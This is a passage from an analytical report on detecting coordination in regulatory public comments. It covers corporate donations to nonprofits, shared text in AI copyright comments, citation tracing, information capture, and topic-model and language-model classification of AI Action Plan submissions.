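S is the similarity between a company's and a nonprofit's comments on one rule. D is 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money in the same or the previous year, and 0 otherwise. The pair average accounts for how similar the two organisations' comments usually are, and the rule average accounts for how similar comments on that rule tend to be. β₁ is the additional similarity associated with a recent donation.

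| What the model holds constant, besides the rule | Excess similarity after a donation | After removing each organisation's usual style |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's and each nonprofit's average | 4.7% of a standard deviation | 5.7% |
| Each pair's average | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Agency, company's industry and type of nonprofit | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The result in the first row is statistically strong. The comparisons in the other two rows are more demanding, but their results are significant only at the looser 10% level.

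These effects are far too small to identify a coordinated pair. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of 6.1% of a standard deviation means that a random pair with a recent donation would be more similar than a random pair without one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if donations made no difference. The study is evidence of a pattern across tens of thousands of pairs, but its scores can't support an accusation against a particular nonprofit.

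Bertrand and colleagues also tested whether donations made soon after a comment predicted similarity, as they should if donations merely reflected a growing shared interest. On their own, these later donations had small effects that were never statistically significant. But when the model included both earlier and later donations, neither was generally significant, so the evidence on timing is weaker for the comments' content than for the decision to comment.

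In the other test, the researchers checked whether companies and nonprofits used similar words to argue opposite positions. They scored how negative each comment was and found no relationship between donations and the gap in tone between companies' and nonprofits' comments. This makes it unlikely that donations systematically went to opponents. It doesn't show that recipients moved closer to their donors' positions, since the gap did not shrink after a donation.

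The pattern has two main explanations. Nonprofits may change what they write in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale", or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them so that those groups can afford to comment. The comparison within pairs weakens the second explanation, but a company could still time its grants to moments when a nonprofit happened to agree with it. Even then, an agency could mistake the nonprofit's decision to comment for independent support.

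Some individual cases fit the first explanation. The Florida branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch filed comments with the state's utility regulator that copied the company's lobbying materials word for word. In Ohio, several nonprofits submitted written testimony in favour of a bailout for the bankrupt utility FirstEnergy Solutions. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, examined the files' metadata and found that a lobbyist for the company had created all of them. Metadata is stronger evidence of a common drafter than any similarity score, although it is easy to remove.

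Most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with lobbying. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. A grant alone is therefore poor evidence that the donor influenced a comment. The grant records also cover only giving through foundations. Direct gifts from companies and their executives are harder to trace, and a donor with something to hide would be more likely to use them.

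Research on lobbying coalitions helps explain why a company would want unlikely allies. Geoffrey Lorenz studied bills in Congress from 2005 to 2014 and found, as Bertrand and colleagues summarise, that committees were more likely to consider bills supported by diverse interests. The size of a coalition and its members' campaign contributions made no such difference. Lorenz did not compare texts, so his study does not show whether coalition members share talking points.

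*Hall of Mirrors* also found that an agency's explanation of its final rule was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when a recent recipient of the company's money had also commented. This may mean that the company got more of the agency's attention. The researchers compared the comments with this explanation, not with the rule itself, so the result does not show that the rule changed.

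### Shared text in two copyright comments

The AI Action Plan docket contains a clearer case. The Copyright Alliance dated its comment 14 March 2025, and the Digital Media Licensing Association (2025) (DMLA), whose members license images and other media, dated its own 15 March. Both comments begin with "BEFORE THE" and the name of the office collecting the comments, laid out like the first page of a court filing. The caption alone would be weak evidence of a link, because lawyers often use this format and the name of the office came from the government's notice.

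The rest of the text leaves little doubt that the comments have a common source. They share five long or distinctive section headings, many nearly identical paragraphs and several footnotes. Both contain the slip "copyrighted protected works" and the same grammatical error, saying that America's copyright laws "is what sets us apart" from China. Both oppose opt-out systems, which would let AI companies use a work unless its owner objected. Each argues that these would fail, using the example of a song that appears on streaming services, in social media videos and on lyrics websites. A song is a natural example for the Copyright Alliance, but less so for an association mainly concerned with visual media.

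One sentence in this passage differs only in that the Alliance writes "copyright owner" where DMLA writes "rights holder". With three-word shingles, the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.79. The full comments would score lower because DMLA left out the Alliance's appeal for a "no touch" approach to copyright and added much of its own material, including examples of companies that license images for AI training and a section on labelling AI-generated content. Judge-Lord's ten-word window would show which parts DMLA had reused.

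The comments do not show who wrote the shared text. The Copyright Alliance's comment has the earlier date, which is consistent with it being the source, but both groups could have adapted someone else's draft. DMLA gives its address as care of a law firm and the Alliance gives its own address, so the comments are not evidence of shared counsel. Neither comment mentions the other organisation, so an official who read only one would not learn that another group had submitted some of the same text.

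This is coordination with an undisclosed common source, but it isn't astroturfing, because both organisations filed under their own names and said whose interests they represent. DMLA's edits also suggest that someone there read the text and adapted it for its members. An agency could reasonably treat the shared passages as one argument that two organisations support.

### An openly joint letter

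Other rights holders disclosed their coordination. The RIAA (2025), the American record industry's trade association, published a single comment signed by ten music and labour organisations, including unions for musicians and actors. The comment endorses the published principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, which call for AI companies to get permission and pay for the works they use. Readers can therefore see who worked together and where some of their ideas came from.

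The letter and the Copyright Alliance's comment both call for licensing through the free market, oppose new exceptions to copyright and urge the government to resist such exceptions abroad. Their wording mostly differs, although both quote the same passage about respect for intellectual property from a 2020 Trump administration document. One would expect such similarities from groups with the same financial interests, and they do not show that the Alliance helped to write the letter.

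Joint letters cause a problem for software that compares pairs of comments. If a letter has ten signatories, the software finds no coordination among them when researchers enter it as one document, but finds 45 perfect matches when they enter it once for each signatory. The best record is one comment with ten names and a note that the coordination is disclosed.

### AI Progress and its members

The government stored one of the comments in a file named after Avoq, a Washington lobbying firm. The comment comes from AI Progress (2025), a coalition that lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. A researcher who relied on the file name would credit the wrong organisation and miss the comment's ties to these eight companies.

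Other documents support this account. A lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists "A.I. Progress, Inc." as a client, care of Avoq, and describes it as an "advocacy coalition". The law firm Finnegan lists the same eight members on its page *Copyright counseling for AI innovators*, where it describes itself as the coalition's legal adviser. None of these documents shows how much each company pays, who drafted the comment or whether every member approved every sentence.

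The comment is not astroturfing either, because it names its members. It is more specific about its backers than the Copyright Alliance's comment, which says the Alliance represents over 2 million creators and 15,000 organisations but does not list them.

If all eight companies in the AI Progress coalition also filed their own comments, these and the coalition's comment would make 36 pairs with a tie documented by the membership list. Researchers could check whether those pairs were more alike than pairs of comments from AI companies outside the coalition. Shared legal citations would add little to this comparison. AI Progress's comment cites four court decisions that all reappear in its April 2026 brief, but they are standard cases that almost anyone defending fair use (the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission) might cite.

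### Shared arguments on opposite sides

Opponents in the copyright dispute also share talking points, which makes it important to compare requests as well as claims.

| Topic | AI Progress | Copyright Alliance and DMLA | Joint letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US copyright law | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Training on copyrighted works without permission | The government should affirm that it is fair use | Courts should decide case by case | Developers should first obtain licences |
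| Foreign competition | Limits on training would help other countries take the lead | Strong copyright gives the US an advantage over China | New exceptions would invite foreign rivals to take American works |
| Disclosure of training data | The government should not require it | Developers should disclose unlicensed works | The government should encourage limited record-keeping and transparency |

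All four comments defend existing copyright law, but they disagree about what it allows. AI Progress warns that China is considering copyright rules that favour AI developers, while the Copyright Alliance warns that weakening American copyright would give up an advantage over China. A program that relied on embeddings could easily match these passages and so link two organisations that want opposite things.

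The two sides even agree in opposing government-run licensing. AI Progress says a statutory scheme, in which the government would set the terms for using copyrighted works, would be unworkable and harm innovation. The joint letter calls for owners to negotiate licences freely and objects to "government-ordered transfers of property". This is a good example of agreement without coordination, because each side has its own reason to oppose such a scheme.

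Vague wording can create false matches on state laws too. AI Progress asks policymakers to resist "undue regulatory burdens", including from state legislation. That is close to a request for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it is not explicit, so a program should not match the comment with one that explicitly requests preemption. By contrast, the advocacy group Demand Progress organised an open letter to Congress against a ban on state AI laws. Its signatories coordinated as openly as the music groups did, so researchers should label it the same way as the music groups' letter.

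Funding is harder to interpret than joint authorship. In October 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, commented on a separate White House RFI about AI innovation. The group wanted the administration to challenge large class actions against AI companies and support the companies' fair use arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reports the group's estimate that the companies could owe as much as $1.5 trillion.

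Bloomberg Law describes the group as "backed by Big Tech companies". The group states in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Both statements can be true, since companies may support a group because they already like its views. Issues on which the partners disagree with one another or with the group would test its independence better than fair use, where its position suits companies facing copyright suits.

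## Shared evidence and citation tracing

Two organisations can write their comments separately and still rely on the same study. If hardly anyone else cites that study, the shared citation may point to a link between them that a comparison of wording would miss. Researchers look for such links with citation tracing. They extract the sources cited in the comments, then identify who produced each source and who else cites it.

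A self-citation is a citation to work from the commenter's own organisation, as when OpenAI cites a paper with an OpenAI author. A shared source is one that two or more comments cite. Both are normal in expert writing. A shared source is evidence of coordination only if there is reason to think the commenters got it from each other or from the same third party.

### From a PDF to a list of sources

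Comments cite sources through hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and follow no common format. For their study of AI dockets, Tran and colleagues converted each PDF to plain text and gave it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, with a separate prompt for each style of citation. The model copied each citation and the sentence it supported, as well as the author's name and affiliation. The study counted only explicit citations, so it excluded mentions such as naming the EU's data protection law without a link or a note.

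To test the model, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand and compared the model's extractions with their own. Precision is the share of the model's extractions that were correct, and recall is the share of the items in the comments that it found.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence containing a citation | 82% | 90% |
| Link | 80% | 82% |
| Footnote or reference | 81% | 81% |
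| Author's name | 89% | 88% |
| Author's affiliation | 76% | 65% |

These scores count near matches as correct. The paper's main text gives a similarity threshold of 0.85 for a near match, but the appendix gives 0.75 for sentences and footnotes and 0.80 for links, so it is unclear how strict the test was. Affiliations scored lowest, although the model had to supply them only where the docket's records did not.

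The next step is to work out which citations refer to the same work, since one comment may link to a paper's PDF while another gives only the authors and year. About 2,500 citations contained a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, the code publishers assign to articles. For another 770, the publishers' database Crossref returned a close match on title, year and first author. The program searched several scholarly databases for the rest. When the researchers checked 161 references, the program had found the right record for 141 (88%).

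Reports from companies, consultancies and think tanks are harder to trace because they often have no identifier and appear in no scholarly database. They may also be the most useful evidence of coordination. Tran and colleagues classified 26,540 citations, of which 14,403 (54%) were to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government sources and 1,678 to legal sources. Most of the websites fell into a category called "other", which could include anything from a technical report to a company's blog.

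Finally, the program links authors to institutions and institutions to commenters. For research articles, it compares the authors' listed affiliations with the commenter's name, web domain and code in a registry of research organisations. For websites, it checks whether the link leads to one of the commenter's own domains. It also has to recognise that Google LLC, Google Inc. and DeepMind belong to the same company. Tran and colleagues used an AI tool to group such names and classify each organisation. The tool was right in 84 of 100 test cases. They kept only its high-confidence answers and classified the remaining 54 organisations by hand.

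### What commenters on AI cite

After removing short comments and duplicates, Tran and colleagues had 2,664 comments, all from dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Businesses were the largest group, with 709. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts in which a few cases are very large. In simplified form, their model is

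ln(expected citations) = business average + difference for commenter type + 1.26 × ln(relative length) + organisation + docket

Relative length is a comment's word count compared with that of a typical comment. The last two terms account for organisations that commented repeatedly and for dockets whose questions invited more evidence. The results below are for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected number |
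|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The four highest groups did not differ significantly from one another, so their order means little. Doubling a comment's length multiplied the expected number of citations by about 2.4.

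Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses but did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, a company and its association could plan their comments together and still share few references.

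The paper has some inconsistencies, though none changes its finding that businesses cited less than other organisations. The text states that universities cited research at 7.84 times the business rate, but a figure shows 8.16. For government bodies citing government sources, the corresponding ratios are 3.33 and 3.41. The numbers in the text follow from a model in the appendix, so the figure may come from a different version. The table for that model lists 26 dockets, not 40. The other 14 may have had no comments left after the exclusions, but the paper does not explain this. The abstract also states that universities and government bodies made significantly more legal citations than businesses, but neither difference is statistically significant in the figure.

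Self-citation was common and highly concentrated. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An organisation's total partly reflects how much it writes, since one that comments on ten dockets has more chances to cite itself. But large differences remained between organisations of the same type after the researchers allowed for length and the number of citations.

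Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in self-citation between types of commenter, although they had expected businesses to cite themselves most, as an earlier study had found for the food industry. In a separate count limited to research articles, 40.3% of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures contradict a statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. The same count includes only 792 self-citations, so most of the 3,817 were probably links to organisations' own websites.

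Preprints, papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but the differences were not significant once the model accounted for length and variation between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Businesses stood out when citing their own research, with preprints making up 64.1% of those citations, compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study.

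### Information capture

Regulators may depend on companies for technical knowledge, which could give those companies power over the rules. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes one way this can happen, called information capture, which is the use of excessive information, and the effort needed to deal with it, to gain control over a regulatory decision.

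The law encourages participants to submit too much. An agency has to consider everything it receives, and a participant who leaves out a point may be unable to raise it in court later, so participants have almost no reason to be brief. As the file grows, groups with less money can no longer afford to read and answer it, so they drop out, and the agency hears mainly from those who remain. A company can win by exhausting its opponents without persuading anyone. Wagner argues that this can happen even if nobody intends it and agency staff try to resist.

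Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, because businesses did not cite more research or other evidence than other commenters. They describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen a decision-maker's choice of policies, and businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy.

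The study is good evidence that businesses do not dominate the supply of citations in AI comments, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory. The theory concerns the total volume of information, whereas the study's main comparison holds length constant. The researchers also removed appended reports and every attachment after the first, which could be a large part of what an overburdened official has to read. And a company does not need to cite anything when it submits its own test results, so it could send an agency 300 pages of internal data and still appear to use little evidence.

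The "honest broker" label has a similar problem, because a group can cite 50 sources that all support the same policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. They also did not examine how commenters used their sources, which matters because a commenter can cite a source to criticise it. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation*, a study of New Zealand's e-cigarette rules, found that health organisations cited some evidence from the tobacco industry, but three of those citations were meant to expose the industry's tactics.

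Nor does the study measure whether the evidence had any effect on officials, since many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

Comments are also only one of the channels Wagner describes, along with letters, calls, meetings and petitions. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) counted the contacts recorded in the files of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industry. Before the agency published a proposal, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with it per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. That is a ratio of about 120 to 1, although the article gives it as at least 170 to 1. Industry then submitted 81% of the comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Tracing citations in the comments would have missed most of this contact because it took place before the comment period opened.

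Wagner and colleagues classified 83% of the significant changes the EPA made in response to comments as weakening the proposed rule. But the students who coded the changes often disagreed, and the study could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The pattern fits information capture, but a simpler explanation is that the EPA needs data about factories and equipment to set limits based on what pollution controls can achieve, and the companies that own the factories and equipment have that data.

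### Scoring shared references

Tran and colleagues did not look for coordination, but a dataset like theirs could support a search for it. Suppose one comment has m references, another has n, and they share k. A simple overlap score is

C = k / √(mn)

If two comments have 30 and 40 references and share 12, their overlap score is 12/√(30 × 40), or 0.35, and their Jaccard similarity is 12/58, or 0.21. The overlap score is less sensitive to differences in the number of references. If all ten references in one comment appear among the 100 in another, the overlap score is 0.32 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.10.

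Both scores treat every source as equally informative, which is a serious weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is well-known voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Agencies may refer to it in their notices, so two strangers could easily both cite it. Two strangers are less likely to both cite a report that a lobbying group commissioned from a small consultancy, since few people would come across it unless someone sent it to them.

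The weight for talking points, w = ln(N / n), works for sources too. In a docket of 1,000 comments, a framework that 400 of them cite has a weight of 0.9, while a report that only two cite has a weight of 6.2. The weighted score is

C = (total w² of the shared sources) / √(total w² of the first list × total w² of the second list)

Suppose the two comments still share 12 references, and 50 comments cite each of their other sources.

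| The 12 shared sources | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 comments cite each one | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Only these two comments cite them | 0.35 | 0.69 |

A successful campaign can partly defeat this weighting. If an organiser persuades 20 groups to cite the commissioned report, the report's weight falls from 6.2 to 3.9 because it now looks more popular. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the weights from earlier dockets on the same subject. They also need to use similar organisations as a baseline, since specialists in one field tend to read the same papers.

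Extraction errors lower the scores too. With a recall of 81%, the program would find a shared reference in both comments only about 66% of the time, so it would detect about eight of the 12. With wrong extractions included, the unweighted score would fall from 0.35 to about 0.23. It would fall further if the program also failed to match different versions of the same reference. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two comments have nothing in common.

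Researchers should keep the original text of each citation even after matching it to an identifier. Two comments that give the same wrong publication year, or use a link with the same tracking code from a newsletter, probably got the citation from the same place. Matching removes these details because it treats different versions of a reference as the same. Even a shared mistake doesn't establish private contact, since one group may have copied a footnote from another's published comment.

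Researchers can also compare comments with the evidence an agency uses. Agencies justify major rules with regulatory impact analyses, which estimate costs and benefits. *Public policy's bibliography* (Desmarais and Hird, 2014) covers the scientific citations in 104 of these analyses and reports large differences between agencies. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) examines how the research cited in the EPA's analyses changed after the public commented on a major emissions rule.

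Costa and colleagues measured how closely the comments resembled the text of the research. Comments from members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest association with changes in the research that the EPA cited. This method is more informative than counting citations because it looks at what the agency did with the evidence. But the study covers only one rule, and similar text does not prove that officials found a paper through a particular comment. They could have heard about it in a meeting with the company that submitted the comment.

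### Who paid for the evidence

Self-citation can be a poor guide to whether a commenter is hiding something. Suppose a university laboratory specialises in testing medical AI. It comments on a rule about such tests, and six of its 15 references are to its own papers. The program would report a self-citation rate of 40%, much higher than for most commenters. But the papers list their authors' names and affiliations, so anyone can see the connection, and there may be few papers by other people to cite. The laboratory may give too little attention to rival findings, but an official can allow for that. The citations do not suggest that it coordinated with anyone.

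Suppose an AI company secretly pays a consultancy for a study concluding that a licensing rule would ruin small firms. The company cites the study in its comment, and so do its trade association and two nonprofits. The program would report no self-citation, because the consultancy is the only listed author. An official might think four organisations had found independent support for the same claim. Checking for overlapping references could reveal the pattern if few other commenters cite the study, but it would not show who paid for the study.

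*'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) examined submissions by four tobacco companies to a 2012 British consultation on standardised cigarette packaging. The companies argued that plain packs would damage the economy and increase smuggling. Evans-Reeves and colleagues obtained 74 of the 83 sources the companies cited for these claims and investigated who was behind each one.

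The researchers first searched the company's submission for a disclosure, then looked for a funding statement in the source. If they found neither, they searched for financial links between the author and the tobacco industry. Of the 74 sources, 35 had such links, and the companies had failed to disclose 32 of them. Two of the three disclosures were unavoidable because the company citing the source was also its author.

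British American Tobacco, for example, quoted the Tobacco Retailers Alliance on the threat to small shops. British American Tobacco and two other tobacco companies funded the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association, which funded the alliance. Japan Tobacco International cited two professors' "expert opinion" without saying that it had commissioned their report. A program that matched authors' affiliations with the name of the company citing them would have missed both connections.

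A financial link does not make a source wrong, but none of the 35 industry-linked sources had been peer reviewed, and 23 contained only opinion. Thirty-two of the 35 discussed packaging directly, compared with nine of the 38 independent sources. The companies seem to have used industry-linked sources for their central claims and independent ones mainly for background. Someone who only counted the sources would have found that about half were independent, without seeing this difference in how they were used.

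*Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) found a related pattern in important comments on whether the US Food and Drug Administration should regulate e-cigarette flavours. Opponents of regulation relied more on sources that had not been peer reviewed and whose authors had conflicts of interest. Neither tobacco study shows that AI companies behave in the same way. The low self-citation rate that Tran and colleagues found for businesses does not rule it out, because they did not investigate who funded the sources in their dataset.

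Funding checks take time and depend on what authors choose to disclose. Researchers can limit the work by starting with the most important sources. *Examining the sources of evidence in e-cigarette policy recommendations* (Smith, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) extracted every citation from 15 public health documents but collected detailed information only on the influential ones. In an AI docket, the best sources to start with would be obscure reports that several organisations cite for the same central claim. If a report's funder also supports those organisations, researchers would have a strong reason to ask how each of them came to cite it.

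## Frames and framing shifts measured with topic models

A trade association can coordinate its members' comments without giving them a letter or a study. It could advise them to argue that every proposed AI rule would help China, and let them write the rest. Their comments might share no long phrases or unusual sources, but they would share a frame. A text's frame is the way it defines a problem, its cause and its remedy, as distinct from the text's subject. Researchers can measure how often a frame appears and whether its use changes over time. Showing that someone organised the change is harder, because the agency's questions, the news or a new government can also change how commenters frame a rule.

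### Topic, position and frame

The artists' template in the AI Action Plan docket and the comment from the company coalition AI Progress share a topic, training AI on copyrighted works, but take opposite positions and frame the issue differently. The artists describe companies taking people's work and destroying their livelihoods, whereas AI Progress describes limits on training as a handicap in international competition.

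Commenters who use the same frame do not always take the same position. AI Progress and the Copyright Alliance both treat losing ground to China as the problem, but disagree about the cause and the remedy. Computer methods tend to detect the shared problem more easily than the disagreement, because both sides describe the problem in the same words.

### How a topic model finds themes

A topic model infers recurring themes from words that tend to occur together. The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. With K topics, the probability that any given word in comment d is the word w is

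P(w | d) = θ_d1 φ_1w + θ_d2 φ_2w + … + θ_dK φ_Kw

Here θ_dk is topic k's share of comment d, and φ_kw is the probability of word w within that topic. Suppose "artist" has a probability of 4% in one topic and 0.1% in another. In a comment that is 80% the first topic and 20% the second, "artist" should make up about 3.2% of the words.

The program has only the words, so it must infer the topics from them. One common method starts by assigning every word to a random topic. It then goes through the words many times, tending to move each one to a topic that is already common in the same comment and already contains the same word. Eventually "artist", "stolen" and "consent" might end up in one topic, and "China", "race" and "adversary" in another.

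A topic model can separate two frames if they use different vocabulary. But it ignores word order, so it may treat "copyright helps us beat China" and "copyright helps China beat us" as identical.

The analyst chooses the number of topics. With ten, a model might group all the copyright comments together, while with 60 it might separate comments about theft from those about job losses. The analyst also names the topics, which can change their meaning. *Citizens at the forefront of the constitutional debate* (2020), a study of a public consultation in Chile, found a topic whose leading words included "education", "quality", "for-free", "secular" and "profit". The researchers labelled it "Education". The label "Demand for free public education" would fit the same words but describe a position instead of a subject.

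A structural topic model adds information about each comment, such as who sent it and when. In simplified form, it gives each topic in each comment a score:

score = b₀ + b₁ × industry + b₂ × later + b₃ × (industry × later) + error

"Industry" is 1 for comments from industry and 0 for others, and "later" is 1 for comments in the later of two dockets. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The change in score is b₂ among other commenters and b₂ + b₃ within industry. Without the last term, the model would force both groups' scores to change by the same amount, and the analyst could miss a shift by industry alone.

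The model can also let the words within a topic differ between groups. *The Unfolding Structure of Arguments in Online Debates* (2021) used this feature to compare how opposing factions discussed the same expected effects of a no-deal Brexit. In AI comments, the same feature could keep copyright as one topic and show that artists tend to write "steal" and "livelihood" where developers write "innovation" and "China". Comparing word choice within a topic comes closer to measuring frames than listing topics does.

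Another method, BERTopic, groups texts by their embeddings and then finds the words that distinguish each group. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) tested both methods on short survey answers. It recommends the structural topic model for studying differences over time or between groups, because that model includes those differences in its estimates and reports their uncertainty. It also found that text preparation and settings can change the results, and it warns that trends make sense only within one model's own set of topics. A researcher who fits separate models to 2023 and 2025 comment dockets therefore cannot assume that "topic 7" is the same theme in both.

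### Classification by language model

A topic model finds themes that the analyst then names, whereas a language model usually assigns comments to categories that the analyst has already written, with definitions and examples. The second method can capture a frame expressed in many different ways, but it may miss anything the analyst did not think to include. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the model propose new categories. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on an EU consultation, where a fixed list would have missed concerns such as age verification.

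Narrow questions can also help. The AI company Imbue analysed about 1,200 individuals' comments from a 2023 consultation on AI accountability. According to Imbue's *The need for trust*, its staff first asked a language model to list each comment's concerns, but got more reliable answers from yes-or-no questions. They compared the model's answers with those of colleagues and paid online workers, then revised the questions. For example, a question about both privacy loss and misuse of data caused confusion, so they asked about privacy loss alone.

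Agreement between two raters can look better than it is, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of comments. If they use six labels equally often, chance agreement is about 17% and kappa is 0.82. If both give one label to 80% of comments and a second label to the rest, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.53. The second case is closer to a docket in which most people complain about the same thing.

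Researchers should also measure errors separately for each kind of commenter. Suppose 20% of companies and 20% of individuals use a frame, but the model detects it in 80% of the companies' polished submissions that use it and only 50% of the individuals' short ones. With no false matches, the measured rates would be 16% for companies and 10% for individuals, even though the true rates are equal. Fan and Yao cite research by Baumann and colleagues showing that the choice of model and prompt can lead to wrong conclusions. Running several reasonable prompts would show whether a finding depends on the wording of one prompt.

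Topic models need human checks. Researchers can read the comments with the largest share of each topic and test whether a finding holds when they change the number of topics. They can also show people a topic's leading words with one word from another topic mixed in. If people cannot pick out the added word, the topic probably does not represent a clear theme.

### Three analyses of the AI Action Plan docket

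At least three groups have mapped the themes of the AI Action Plan comments, each with a different design.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic models and word frequencies to compare comments from groups such as individuals, academics and the private sector. They then compared each group's topics with those of the finished plan. Individuals wrote mainly about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with developing AI. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

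Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to assign each comment a primary and a secondary "worldview". The six possible worldviews came from their own earlier work: Accelerationist, Responsible AI Advocate, Open AI Innovator, Safety Advocate, Public Interest AI and National Security Hawk. They also read 45 organisations' responses closely.

IFP used AI to extract 4,784 specific recommendations from 721 organisations' submissions, an average of 6.6 per organisation, and grouped them into 20 topics. A recommendation could have more than one topic. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, evidence about AI's risks for 605 and export controls for 194.

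| | Karakanta and colleagues | Carvão and colleagues | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Comments grouped by type of sender, and the final plan | 9,583 comments, after discarding 485 | 721 organisations' submissions |
| Categories | Topics inferred from words | Six worldviews chosen in advance | 20 topics grouped from recommendations |
| What the categories mainly capture | Subjects | Mixtures of positions and frames | Requests for action |

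The worldview labels depend heavily on the prompt, which Carvão and colleagues published in full. The prompt lists "compete with China" as a typical Accelerationist phrase, but "global technology race" and "adversary" as typical of a National Security Hawk. A separate rule assigns the Hawk label to comments that emphasise American leadership in international competition. A company that called copyright limits a gift to China could therefore receive either label or both. "Containment" is on the lists for both Safety Advocates and Hawks. The prompt also tells the model to look beyond key phrases to the writer's priorities, which should prevent some mistakes but leaves more to the model's judgement.

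In an initial test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on the type of institution in about 99% of cases and on the worldview in about 85%. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost less, refined the prompt and later corrected a few errors by hand. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, since both models can make the same mistake. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the final prompt and does not correct the 85% for chance agreement.

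The grouping of commenters is a more serious problem. Carvão and colleagues' "Civil Society" category contains 9,318 comments from individuals, universities and charities, but also from governments, large companies outside technology and every trade association. By IFP's count, individuals sent 9,313 of the docket's comments. Even if all 485 discarded comments came from individuals, individuals would still have written about 95% of the comments in Civil Society. The chart for this group therefore mostly shows what individuals wrote, while the paper's account of civil society relies on organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

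None of the six worldviews fits someone who rejects AI altogether. The model found no valid second label for 463 Civil Society comments. According to Carvão and colleagues, these comments commonly described AI as theft from creative workers, and some called for a halt to its development. The researchers also discarded comments that made no constructive proposal, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". Discarding them makes sense in a study of policy ideas, but it removes evidence from a study of framing, because calling AI a scam is a way of defining the problem.

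IFP judged that over 90% of individuals' submissions lacked substance, while Carvão and colleagues discarded less than 5% of the whole docket. Applying IFP's standard before running Carvão and colleagues' prompt would have removed most of the individuals' submissions and could have produced very different proportions.

Despite these differences, the analyses agree that individuals and technology companies had different priorities. Carvão and colleagues found that frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, mostly favoured speed and light regulation, though Anthropic notably emphasised safety. IFP also found that frontier developers tended to focus on infrastructure and deregulation, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is fairly good evidence of a real divide.

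Other apparent disagreements may come from differences in method. IFP classified about 95% of individuals' comments as related to copyright, whereas Karakanta and colleagues emphasised AI's effects on life. A comment about stolen artwork and lost income fits both descriptions. When nearly all comments mention copyright, a topic model may separate them by what else they mention, such as jobs.

IAPP also found that the plan left out copyright, a major concern of individuals. But Karakanta and colleagues' comparison with the plan cannot show that companies' comments shaped it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the government had already committed itself to American leadership in AI and fewer burdens on business, so companies' comments and the plan would have shared these themes even if no official had read the comments.

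### The composition error

A framing shift is a change in how the same kind of commenter describes an issue. The overall share of comments that use a frame can also change because the mix of commenters changes. Mistaking this second kind of change for a framing shift is the composition error.

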